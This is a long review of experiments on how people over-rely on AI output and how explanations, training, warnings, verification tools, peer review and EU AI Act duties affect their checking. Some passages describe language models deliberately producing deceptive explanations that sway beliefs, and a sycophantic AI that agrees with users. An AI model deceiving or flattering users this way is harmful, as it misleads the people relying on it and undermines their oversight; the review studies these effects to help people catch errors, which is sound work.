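Some explanations make errors harder to find. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to judge news headlines with help from an AI. The AI labelled each headline true or false and sometimes added an explanation, either honest or deceptive. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did. They also strengthened belief in false headlines and weakened belief in true ones more than a wrong label alone did.

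The researchers had the model produce deceptive explanations on purpose, which an office chatbot would not normally do. But a model's justification of its own mistake can look much the same to the reader. A false explanation is not limited to the facts, as an honest one is, so it can include whatever would make the claim convincing.

People found explanations less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons. Danry and colleagues therefore recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments. That would help with some errors, including the one about Brazil, but not with valid arguments from false premises. If the chatbot's explanation is that the law requires one week's notice per year of service and the employee has worked for four years, the conclusion of four weeks' notice follows even if the chatbot is wrong about the law. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive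 AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), found that people with a more reflective style of thinking were not necessarily better protected.

### Steps a reader can check

An explanation helps a user judge an answer when it contains steps the user can check. In the notice example, the manager can look up the employee's start date in the personnel file, do the multiplication herself and read the rule in the statute. These checks work even if the chatbot didn't arrive at four weeks this way. If it instead writes that it "carefully considered the relevant employment guidance", she has nothing to check, even if the statement is true.

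Some of these checks need information from outside the chat. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures whether justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and reports that improving them on this measure requires adding outside information suited to the subject. This fits the findings on the exam problems, where participants could follow an argument but could not test it independently, and did only a little better than chance.

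Explanations can also make people less likely to look at such information. In *Show me the evidence*, participants opened the evidence behind a fact-checking verdict less often when they also had an explanation in words. They went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. That is sensible when the flaw is visible, but a fluent explanation with a missing step gives them no reason to check the evidence. In the data extraction experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had only a model's explanation worked fastest and missed the most errors.

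The order in which a product shows sources and explanations might therefore matter. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation, so that people see them before reading a satisfying argument, but they didn't test this. With this order, the manager would see the text of the statute, including any exception for staff on probation, before the chatbot's argument that four weeks is right.

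## Experiments that teach users how the system works

Putting sources above the explanation changes what the manager sees first, but not what she believes about the chatbot. Her employer could try to change her beliefs with a video or workshop on how language models work, and some employers must train their staff by law (covered in the next section). If she understands why a model makes false statements, she may know which statements to check. But she already has expectations from using the chatbot, and these may outweigh what the training teaches her.

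### Guessing from one answer to the next

Nobody can try a chatbot on every possible question, so people judge it by the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions about subjects such as law, business and mathematics.

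For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change what people expected of the other. Vafa and colleagues could predict fairly well when people would change their minds, using a small language model. It predicted, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry would change what people expected of answers about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom wouldn't change what they expected in arithmetic. It also predicted that people would change their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

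These guesses are sensible for a person but can be wrong for a language model. Llama-2 70B, an open model from 2023, worked out who was playing which position in one football puzzle, then failed a nearly identical one.

In theory, people can therefore get worse results from a better model. Suppose one model can only do arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it solve multivariable problems may trust it with all their mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

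To test whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers:

$$\text{score} = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the probability people would give that it is right, and *α* sets how much wrong answers count. The researchers averaged this over many questions and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for medical advice, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

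Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence, but the gap is small. With that weighting, the score depends almost entirely on the wrong answers, and it implies that people would give those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model wrote them. People were therefore about as bad at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes as Alpaca's. They also judged an unnamed model, and the estimates of what they would believe came from the small language model.

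### Judging difficulty by human standards

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) suggests that people misjudge a model partly because they assume that what is difficult for them is also difficult for the model. The researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. It failed about one problem in five, whether people found the problem easy or hard.

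Another 911 people then predicted how ChatGPT would do on particular problems. Their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of solving a problem fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the human failure rate, when it should hardly have changed. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

This habit can lead to overreliance. In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether a human or an AI should solve a problem, and saw whether their choice had succeeded each time. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so the best plan was to use the AI only for the hard ones. After 60 rounds, 34% of the people who saw an AI with a name and a human-like way of typing still chose it for every problem. Only 15% of those who saw the same AI described as a "black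 box" did so, though nobody had taught them anything about how it worked.

The same habit can also lead to underreliance. Dewey is a chatbot that gives parenting advice, and most of its answers were very useful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. These answers were all equally useless, but some were closer to what the user had asked. If someone asks which car seat to choose, for instance, advice on where to install one is no more helpful than advice on baby food, but it is a more human misunderstanding. When offered a link to either Dewey or a set of parenting articles, 49% of the people who had seen the more human mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones.

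A manager who sees a chatbot draft a complicated contract may assume that it got the dates right. Another who sees it miscount the letters in a word may refuse to use it for contracts. More experience may not correct these assumptions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

These experiments used GPT-4 and older models. Current models would solve most of the problems in them, so the specific surprises are out of date. But people may still judge difficulty by human standards, and a model that rarely fails gives them fewer chances to learn where it fails.

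Lessons could cover those weak spots directly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes plain summaries of how a model is likely to behave, since a score of 85% on a standard test means little to most users. Earlier studies that tried to teach people the patterns in a model's errors reported limited benefits. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) suggests that this may be partly because of how researchers measured success. A test that counts only correct final answers misses people who have learned when to distrust a chatbot but can't solve the problem themselves.

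### Two videos about a writing assistant

Rismani and colleagues tested a more common kind of lesson, which explains how the system works. They expected people who understood a writing assistant to catch more of its mistakes. From 295 volunteers, they chose 48 who had written cover letters before but knew little about AI writing tools. Most of the 48 were in their twenties.

The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to watch a how-to video of just under four minutes, which gave them a functional mental model by showing what the assistant's features did. The other half watched a how-it-works video of almost nine minutes, intended to give them a structural mental model. It contained the same material but also explained that a language model generates a set of suggestions, that the software filters them, and that the text already in the letter affects what the model suggests.

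Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever they pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered five continuations written by GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The researchers arranged for two of the five to contain a spelling or grammar mistake. Participants could also type instructions into a box to steer the suggestions.

People who saw the longer video correctly answered an average of 2.4 out of three questions about the assistant's inner workings, compared with 1.2 for those who saw the how-to video. But they also accepted more of the planted mistakes.

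| | How-to video | How-it-works video | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Accepted suggestions with a mistake, per 100 words of the letter | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.015 |
| Requests for suggestions, per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 | 0.41 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Characters deleted soon after accepting a suggestion, relative to the text accepted | 17% | 18% | 0.87 |
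| Instructions typed, per 100 words | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.73 |
| Share of the letter that participants wrote themselves | 61% | 58% | 0.31 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the videos had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. By that standard, the two groups differed in how many mistakes they accepted relative to the length of their letters, but not in how they controlled the assistant (the last five rows).

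Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, suggested 1.6 corrections per 100 words in the finished letters of people who had seen the how-to video and significantly more in those of people who had seen the how-it-works video. The difference was moderate in size. Two of the researchers also rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant difference between the groups.

Both groups avoided most of the mistakes. Since 40% of the suggestions contained a mistake, people who chose at random would have accepted far more mistakes than either group did.

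### Overtrust and other explanations

Rismani and colleagues suggest, as one plausible reading, that the longer explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent, so that people trusted it too much. They note that people who saw the how-it-works video rated the assistant easier to use (4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9), though the difference was not significant once the researchers allowed for the number of ratings they compared.

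The evidence for overtrust is weak. The questionnaire after the task had no question about how much people trusted the assistant. Everyone noticed that some suggestions contained mistakes, and both groups mostly disagreed with the statement that the suggestions were error-free. People who know about the mistakes and accept some anyway may care more about a sentence's content than its spelling. Rismani and colleagues also consider this possible.

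The length of the video could be another reason, since people may have been less attentive after nine minutes of explanation. When asked whether the assistant relied on AI, a fifth of them answered wrongly, while everyone who had seen the how-to video answered correctly. The researchers think they misread the question, perhaps partly because of the longer video. If they were reading less carefully by then, they may have read the suggestions less carefully too. An equally long video about something else would have made a fairer comparison.

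By chance, the how-to group also had more native English speakers, 16 out of 24 compared with 10. When the analysis accounted for native language, the difference in accepted mistakes per word was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.073).

A pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite. After the how-to video, 22% of the suggestions people accepted contained mistakes, compared with 11% after the how-it-works video. The pilot was too small to contradict a study of 48 people, but the difference in results is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more participants.

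Rismani and colleagues chose spelling and grammar mistakes because people agree on what counts as an error, but knowing how a language model works is little help in spotting a misspelled word. If anything, someone who has learned that a model produces likely text should expect good grammar and watch for invented facts. Planting a qualification that the applicant doesn't have would be a better test. The outline of the longer video also includes nothing about the kinds of mistakes the assistant makes.

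The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that explaining how a model works doesn't automatically make people check more carefully, but much weaker evidence that the explanation makes them careless.

### Machine, tool or companion

Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues tested shorter videos on many more people in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to one of four groups. One video presented language models as machines and explained, with an example, how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools for jobs such as summarising text, and a third as companions that might connect with people. The fourth group saw no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as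 remembering things or having intentions.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.8, compared with 2.4 for everyone else. It affected ratings of both thinking and feeling, but people still didn't believe a language model could get tired. The machine video had no clear effect on these beliefs, but it made people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted.

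People who attributed more of a mind to the models didn't necessarily trust them more. Participants who saw the companion video reported less trust in the models' output than those who saw the tool video (4.3 compared with 4.8). Teaching people that chatbots are less human-like than they think might therefore leave their trust unchanged.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to another 604 people and tested how they used an AI's answers. Each person got eight difficult yes-or-no questions, along with answers from Theta, the fictitious AI from Kim and colleagues' experiment on explanations and sources. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its explanations contradicted themselves for half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones.

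The videos had no measurable effect on reliance overall. People gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The contradictions lowered agreement from 85% to 62%. This is stronger evidence than Kim and colleagues had, because the contradictions were planned.

The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. Those who had seen it agreed with 57% of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 87% of the others, a significantly larger gap than among people who saw no video. This is the best evidence in either video study that explaining how models work can change how people read an answer. But Theta's contradictory answers were right as often as they were wrong, so people who rejected more of them didn't necessarily catch more errors. Contradictions may be a better warning sign at work than they were in this experiment.

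### Reading about ChatGPT and practising with it

Few trials of AI literacy training measure whether people reject wrong answers. Puppart and Aru (2025) measured this in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned final-year high school students to a control group or to read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. The students then solved mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's advice, which was wrong half the time.

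Students adopted the wrong advice 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. But those who had read it ignored more of the correct advice. The text seems to have made them more suspicious without helping them tell good advice from bad.

A two-hour workshop in a French middle school had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended it with 40 who did not. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why they can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

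Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, which in most cases ran on GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information that the chatbot needed. The workshop group used 52% of the incomplete prompts unchanged, compared with 67% in the other group. After using one unchanged, the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. When judging whether answers were correct, the workshop group also distinguished better between answers to complete and incomplete prompts. Their own final answers scored modestly higher.

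The workshop doesn't seem to have made pupils suspicious of everything. They used the complete prompts almost as often as the other group (74% compared with 79%, a difference that could be chance). Practice may explain why the result differed from Puppart and Aru's trial, because it gave pupils something specific to look for. But the workshop also lasted longer and combined practice with an explanation of how models work, so nobody can tell which of these helped.

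The study has other limitations. The school's timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so assignment was not random. Clerc and colleagues also left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test, and 19 who didn't finish all six problems. If these were mostly weaker pupils from the workshop group, the results overstate the workshop's benefit. The pupils were 13 to 15 years old, and the workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources, the skill the office manager needs most.

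Training can also affect the answer itself, by changing what users write. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied conversations in which an AI helped people with a ranking task. When people's mistakes carried over into the AI's replies, both the advice and their final results got worse. Lessons in AI literacy and prompting made the AI less likely to copy a user's incorrect ranking directly, but they didn't stop other mistakes from spreading into its advice. The manager could learn not to write "it's four weeks, isn't it?" and still mislead the chatbot by describing the employee's contract incorrectly.

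### Better scores and better intentions

Other trials measure what people know or intend to do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who trained by playing the role of a language model scored higher on AI literacy than a control group (55.2 compared with 51.4). They did better on items about AI concepts and data, but scored about the same on recognising when an AI is trying to persuade them (5.5 compared with 5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance). People can therefore score higher overall without improving at the skill that matters for a particular job.

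Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested brief lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions, presented as either an animation or a set of images, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*. Their analysis covered 592 Australian adults without a university education. Both lessons made people less willing to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems, but had no effect on their willingness to ask about lower-risk ones. This selective caution is more useful than the general suspicion in Puppart and Aru's trial. It may also be easier to teach, because people can often recognise a serious health question without knowing the answer. However, Ayre and colleagues measured what people intended to ask, and someone who decides to ask anyway still has to judge the reply.

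People's impressions of their AI skills are a poor guide to how well they will perform. In the French study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about generative AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot or how well they scored. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people using ChatGPT overestimated their performance, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it more. The research compared people who already differed in literacy, so it doesn't show that training causes overconfidence. Even so, an employer can't rely on a feedback form to find out whether a course has made staff better at checking answers. It would need to give staff a mix of right and wrong answers from their own field, and count how many of each they accept before and after the course.

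## Warnings, checking tools and workplace rules

An employer can also try to improve how staff check AI output without changing what they believe about it. A warning might prompt the office manager who asked about notice periods to check the answer, and a ready-made search might help her find the statute. A rule that a colleague must read her letter would add another chance to catch a mistake. These measures help at different stages of checking, and researchers have tested some far more than others.

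### Warnings

A warning targets the first step, the decision to check. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning modelled on the one ChatGPT displayed at the time. In January 2024, 419 US adults each read 18 answers from GPT-3.5. Six were correct, six contained a subtle fabrication and six an obvious one. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

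The warning lowered people's accuracy ratings for both kinds of false answer and had no significant effect on their ratings of correct ones. A warning should do this, but the effect was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of how false an answer was on its accuracy rating was 0.59, while the effect of the warning in making people more suspicious of false answers was 0.01. People who saw the warning pressed "dislike" more often but were about as willing to share the answers as people who did not.

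Participants only rated the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a warning leads anyone to look something up. They also saw the warning for only about 15 minutes, while an office worker sees it for months and may stop noticing it.

A warning can change how people see a chatbot without much changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warning banners with 2,610 participants. The banners appeared above a chat with a sycophantic AI, one that tended to agree with the user. A banner saying only that the system was an AI made no measurable difference to how people saw it. Banners that disclosed the sycophancy, with or without its possible impact, made the AI seem less objective but had little effect on how far its advice influenced people.

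*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) argues that disclaimers can backfire because some people take them as a sign of honesty. The evidence is a few written comments in a survey of 52 people. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. That question was a poor measure, since people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, and people who saw one rated it at 3.2 to 3.4.

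### Making people think before they accept an answer

Some designs, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, interrupt users so that they have to think before accepting an answer. In an early experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, these designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people found the most effective ones frustrating.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o. In the study, 400 US adults answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered first without help, then saw the advice and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

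One group saw a disclaimer under the advice telling them to verify it. For another group, the researchers highlighted the words the model had given a low probability. A third group got an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers only the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| What people saw | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ratio |
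|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Advice that only implied the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The ratio is the second column divided by the third (the published ratios use unrounded figures). A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. They may also have reduced how often people followed right advice, though those drops could be due to chance.

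Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (*p* = 0.04). Bo and colleagues compared ratios 12 times across the two tasks, using several definitions of following the advice, and no other result was significant. One significant result in 12 would not be surprising even if none of the designs worked, which weakens the evidence for the disclaimer. The disclaimer also did not clearly improve the ratio on the bean task.

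On the bean task, leaving out the answer meant that people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. They moved towards unhelpful advice 57% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw the full advice, but they also moved towards helpful advice less often (67% compared with 91%). They took nearly twice as long over the advice as people who saw it in full, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. The disclaimer added little time.

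None of the designs significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures tend to reduce reliance whether or not the advice is right. The researchers asked participants not to consult other sources, so they could not improve their answers by checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which sorts earlier experiments by what they measured, lists this one under reliance, not verification. A disclaimer that tells people to verify an answer might work better when they can consult other sources.

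### Questions about the AI's plan

A more specific question might direct people's attention to where an error is likely to be. Some AI tools write a plan before they carry out a task. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions about such plans. In the summer of 2025, 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States reviewed plans and drafts by GPT-4o for five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews of an app. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft.

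One group of participants had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of the plan. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

According to the abstract, the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered it missed the fewest errors, but the difference was significant only when they were compared with people who answered the what-if question. No group did significantly better than the people who only clicked the button.

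A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, gives the opposite result. People who answered the question about assumptions had less than half the odds of judging the output correctly, compared with people who got no question. The analysis also reverses the finding that people did worse on the tasks with errors, so the researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong judgements. If so, the adjusted result would favour the question about assumptions.

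The questions didn't clearly increase participants' reported workload. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although those who answered it missed the most errors. An employer that chose between the two questions based on staff preference might therefore pick the worse one.

### A tool that helps people verify edits

Users who decide to check a model's output still need to find a source to check it against. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes InkSync, a text editor with a chatbot that suggests edits. When an edit adds information that wasn't in the document, the editor flags it as unverified and offers a "Verify" button, which lists web searches that the writer can open in Google. The writer can then accept or dismiss the edit. Afterwards, an audit view highlights all the text that came from the AI so that someone can check it again.

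The language model's task in this design is simple, because it only has to detect whether a statement is new, not whether it is true. When the researchers labelled 200 edits by hand, they agreed with the model 97.5% of the time. The design also doesn't depend on what the writer believes about chatbots, since a person who thinks the chatbot looks everything up sees the same flag as one who knows that it doesn't.

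In the test, 35 people customised emails from a fictional travel agency with help from GPT-4. The researchers told the model to put subtle factual errors into about half of its edits. People kept out 44% of the inaccurate edits when they had the flags and searches, compared with 23% without them. By the end of an audit of the emails edited with these aids, people had rejected or marked as incorrect 73% of the inaccurate edits.

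Each check took 44 seconds on average, and people made about two per email, so checking took roughly a minute and a half of a five-minute task. They still accepted more than half of the inaccurate edits, partly because they checked only about a third of all the edits the chatbot suggested. The audit took up to another five minutes.

The comparison covers only inaccurate edits, so it doesn't show whether the flags also led people to reject accurate ones. Participants also seem to have done the task without the aids first, so some of the improvement may have come from learning that this chatbot made mistakes. But the gain from 23% to 73% is large, and is some of the best evidence that people can catch more errors if a tool flags what to check and gives them a quick way to check it.

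InkSync also made correction easy, since a writer could dismiss an edit with one click. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI were also less likely to correct one, so beliefs can affect correction too.

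### Tools that display reasoning

A different layout can help people find an error in a long solution. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates review solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read the solutions as ordinary text. The other groups saw the same steps as colour-coded text, simple code or a diagram, with buttons to move through them.

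| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Colour-coded text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so someone who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90% in the first column, better than any group. The second column is more convincing because a faulty step is hard to locate by guessing. The differences in time between the formats could be due to chance.

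The experiment included only one correct solution per student, so it provides little evidence about whether these formats make people reject good answers. A reader could also find the errors from the problem itself, which wouldn't be possible with a false statement about the law.

A tool that helps people find errors faster may not help them find more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies on displays of an AI agent's actions. With a standard list of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that greatly affected the result. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgements weren't meaningfully more accurate.

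### Review by a colleague

Most of these experiments used online participants, students or volunteers who worked alone. Employers can also require a second person to read AI-assisted work before it goes out, which gives the organisation another chance to catch an error, whatever the first person believed about the model. But no trial seems to have compared error rates in AI-assisted work with and without such a rule. The audit in the InkSync study comes closest.

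Tests of scientific peer review suggest that careful readers miss most major errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials in which reviewers read papers containing major errors. None of the trials involved AI output. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. Short training courses helped only modestly.

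If each reviewer finds a third of the errors, two reviewers would find 56% between them, provided that one's misses are unrelated to the other's. In practice they will probably find fewer, because both are likely to overlook the subtle errors. A second reader with a different task, such as opening every reference, may therefore catch more of the remaining errors than one who rereads the whole text.

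Review has also failed to catch errors in AI output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a court case in which a lawyer's filing cited cases that didn't exist. The trial court relied on them in its order, and an appeal court later set the order aside. Reviewers for leading conferences have also passed papers with invented references.

An AI model can serve as a second reviewer that doesn't get tired. In one comparison covered by *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and a third check of the disagreements found mistakes on both sides. In another comparison the paper covers, agents that reviewed 72 student research projects reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation. This suggests giving a person and a model different parts of the work to check.

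### Responsibility, disclosure and time

A rule can also make one person responsible for a document's accuracy, to counter the belief that a colleague has already checked it. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) offers some indirect support. Students on a course reported how they had checked AI output in individual and team assignments. About 8% reported no checking when they worked alone, compared with 33% in teams. The share who reported running tests fell from 33% alone to 14% in teams.

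The assignments also differed in other ways, and 61% of the students reported no checking on the first team project, so part of the change may be due to that project. Nobody tested whether naming a responsible student would have helped.

Responsibility also has to come with some control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a company doesn't create real accountability by naming a responsible manager who neither understands the system nor can change it. *Don't blame me* (2026) similarly argues that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they contributed to it and understand how they could have prevented it. If the office manager has to sign off 200 AI-written letters in an afternoon, the firm knows whom to blame for mistakes, but her signature does little to make the letters accurate.

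Disclosure rules require staff to say when they have used AI. They are meant to help the next reader, who might otherwise assume that a colleague researched and wrote the text, and so check it less. No study described here measures whether disclosure reduces errors, and staff who expect disapproval have a reason not to comply. A general label such as "written with AI" may also have little effect, as the banner experiment suggests. A more specific note, such as "ChatGPT suggested the figure of four weeks and I haven't looked at the statute", would tell the reader what to check.

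Employers can also set aside time for checking. At the InkSync rate of 44 seconds per check, a report with 20 factual claims would take about 15 minutes. Some workers in the survey by Lee and colleagues said they didn't think critically because they lacked time, so extra time could well help them. There seems to be no trial of whether staff who get this time use it for checking or leave fewer errors.

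### The measures compared

| Measure | Step it acts on | Belief it addresses | Evidence | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Deciding to check | The answer is reliable | Slightly lower ratings of false answers (Nahar and colleagues); better use of advice on one of two tasks (Bo and colleagues) | Little extra time; people may stop noticing it |
| Highlighting of uncertain words | Deciding what to check | All parts of the answer are equally reliable | Less use of wrong advice on logic questions | More time; lower opinion of the AI; possibly less use of right advice |
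| Implied answer | Deciding whether to accept | None directly | Less use of wrong advice on both tasks | Up to twice the time; less use of helpful advice on one task |
| Question about the AI's assumptions | Looking for the error | The AI understood the task | Fewer missed errors than with a what-if question, but no clear gain over no question (Ghosh and colleagues) | No clear increase in reported workload |
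| Flags, searches and an audit | Choosing a check, making it and correcting the text | None directly | 73% of inaccurate edits rejected or marked, compared with 23% (*Beyond the Chat*) | 44 seconds per check, plus the audit; effect on accurate edits unknown |
| Interactive display of reasoning | Finding the error | None directly | More faulty steps located (Zhou and colleagues) | No clear change in time; effect on correct answers barely tested |
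| Required review | Catching what the first person missed | None directly | No trial found on AI-assisted work; reviewers of research papers miss most major errors | A second person's time |
| Named responsibility | Deciding to check | Someone else has checked | Students report less checking in teams | Blame for people who have no control |
| Disclosure of AI use | A colleague's decision to check | A person researched and wrote this | No trial found | Staff may hide their use |
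| Time set aside | Making the check | None directly | No trial found | Less time saved by using AI |

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union has made some of these measures a legal duty. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which include software that employers use to select job applicants or decide on dismissals. A general chatbot that the manager asks about notice periods would normally not count as high-risk.

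Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, companies that develop high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Whoever oversees a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

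These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in eight areas listed in the Act. High-risk systems in certain regulated products have until August 2028. The amendment didn't change the oversight duties. Raposo (2026) criticises the amendment in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* for delaying the deadlines without fixing what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems.

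The Act's duty on AI literacy took effect earlier and is broader, covering ordinary office chatbots as well as high-risk software. In the 2024 wording of Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, organisations that develop or use AI must take measures to ensure "to their best extent" that staff who work with it have sufficient AI literacy. Organisations must take into account what staff already know and how they will use the system. Employers should check the amended text before relying on this wording, because the European Commission had proposed replacing the duty with one on itself and national governments only to encourage training.

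Article 4 does not require a particular course or test, so an employer could comply by giving staff a text about how ChatGPT works. However, such a text did not significantly reduce overreliance in Puppart and Aru's trial.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has also required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty does not cover an employee who passes an AI-written draft to a colleague. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Readers who are not told because of this exception depend on the quality of the review.

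### Whether people can do the checking

Duties of oversight protect people only if the person in charge can recognise a wrong output. The instructions for workshop participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) include the objection that organisations use AI only where it performs very well, which makes its remaining errors hard to detect, and that people don't manage to make it more accurate.

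*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists that supports the concern. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The product was simulated and wasn't a language model, but the radiologists were professionals judging material from their own field.

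Rare errors are even harder to catch. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on AI-written clinical notes that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A doctor would read about 68 cases for every hallucination, and would find it difficult to stay alert for that long.

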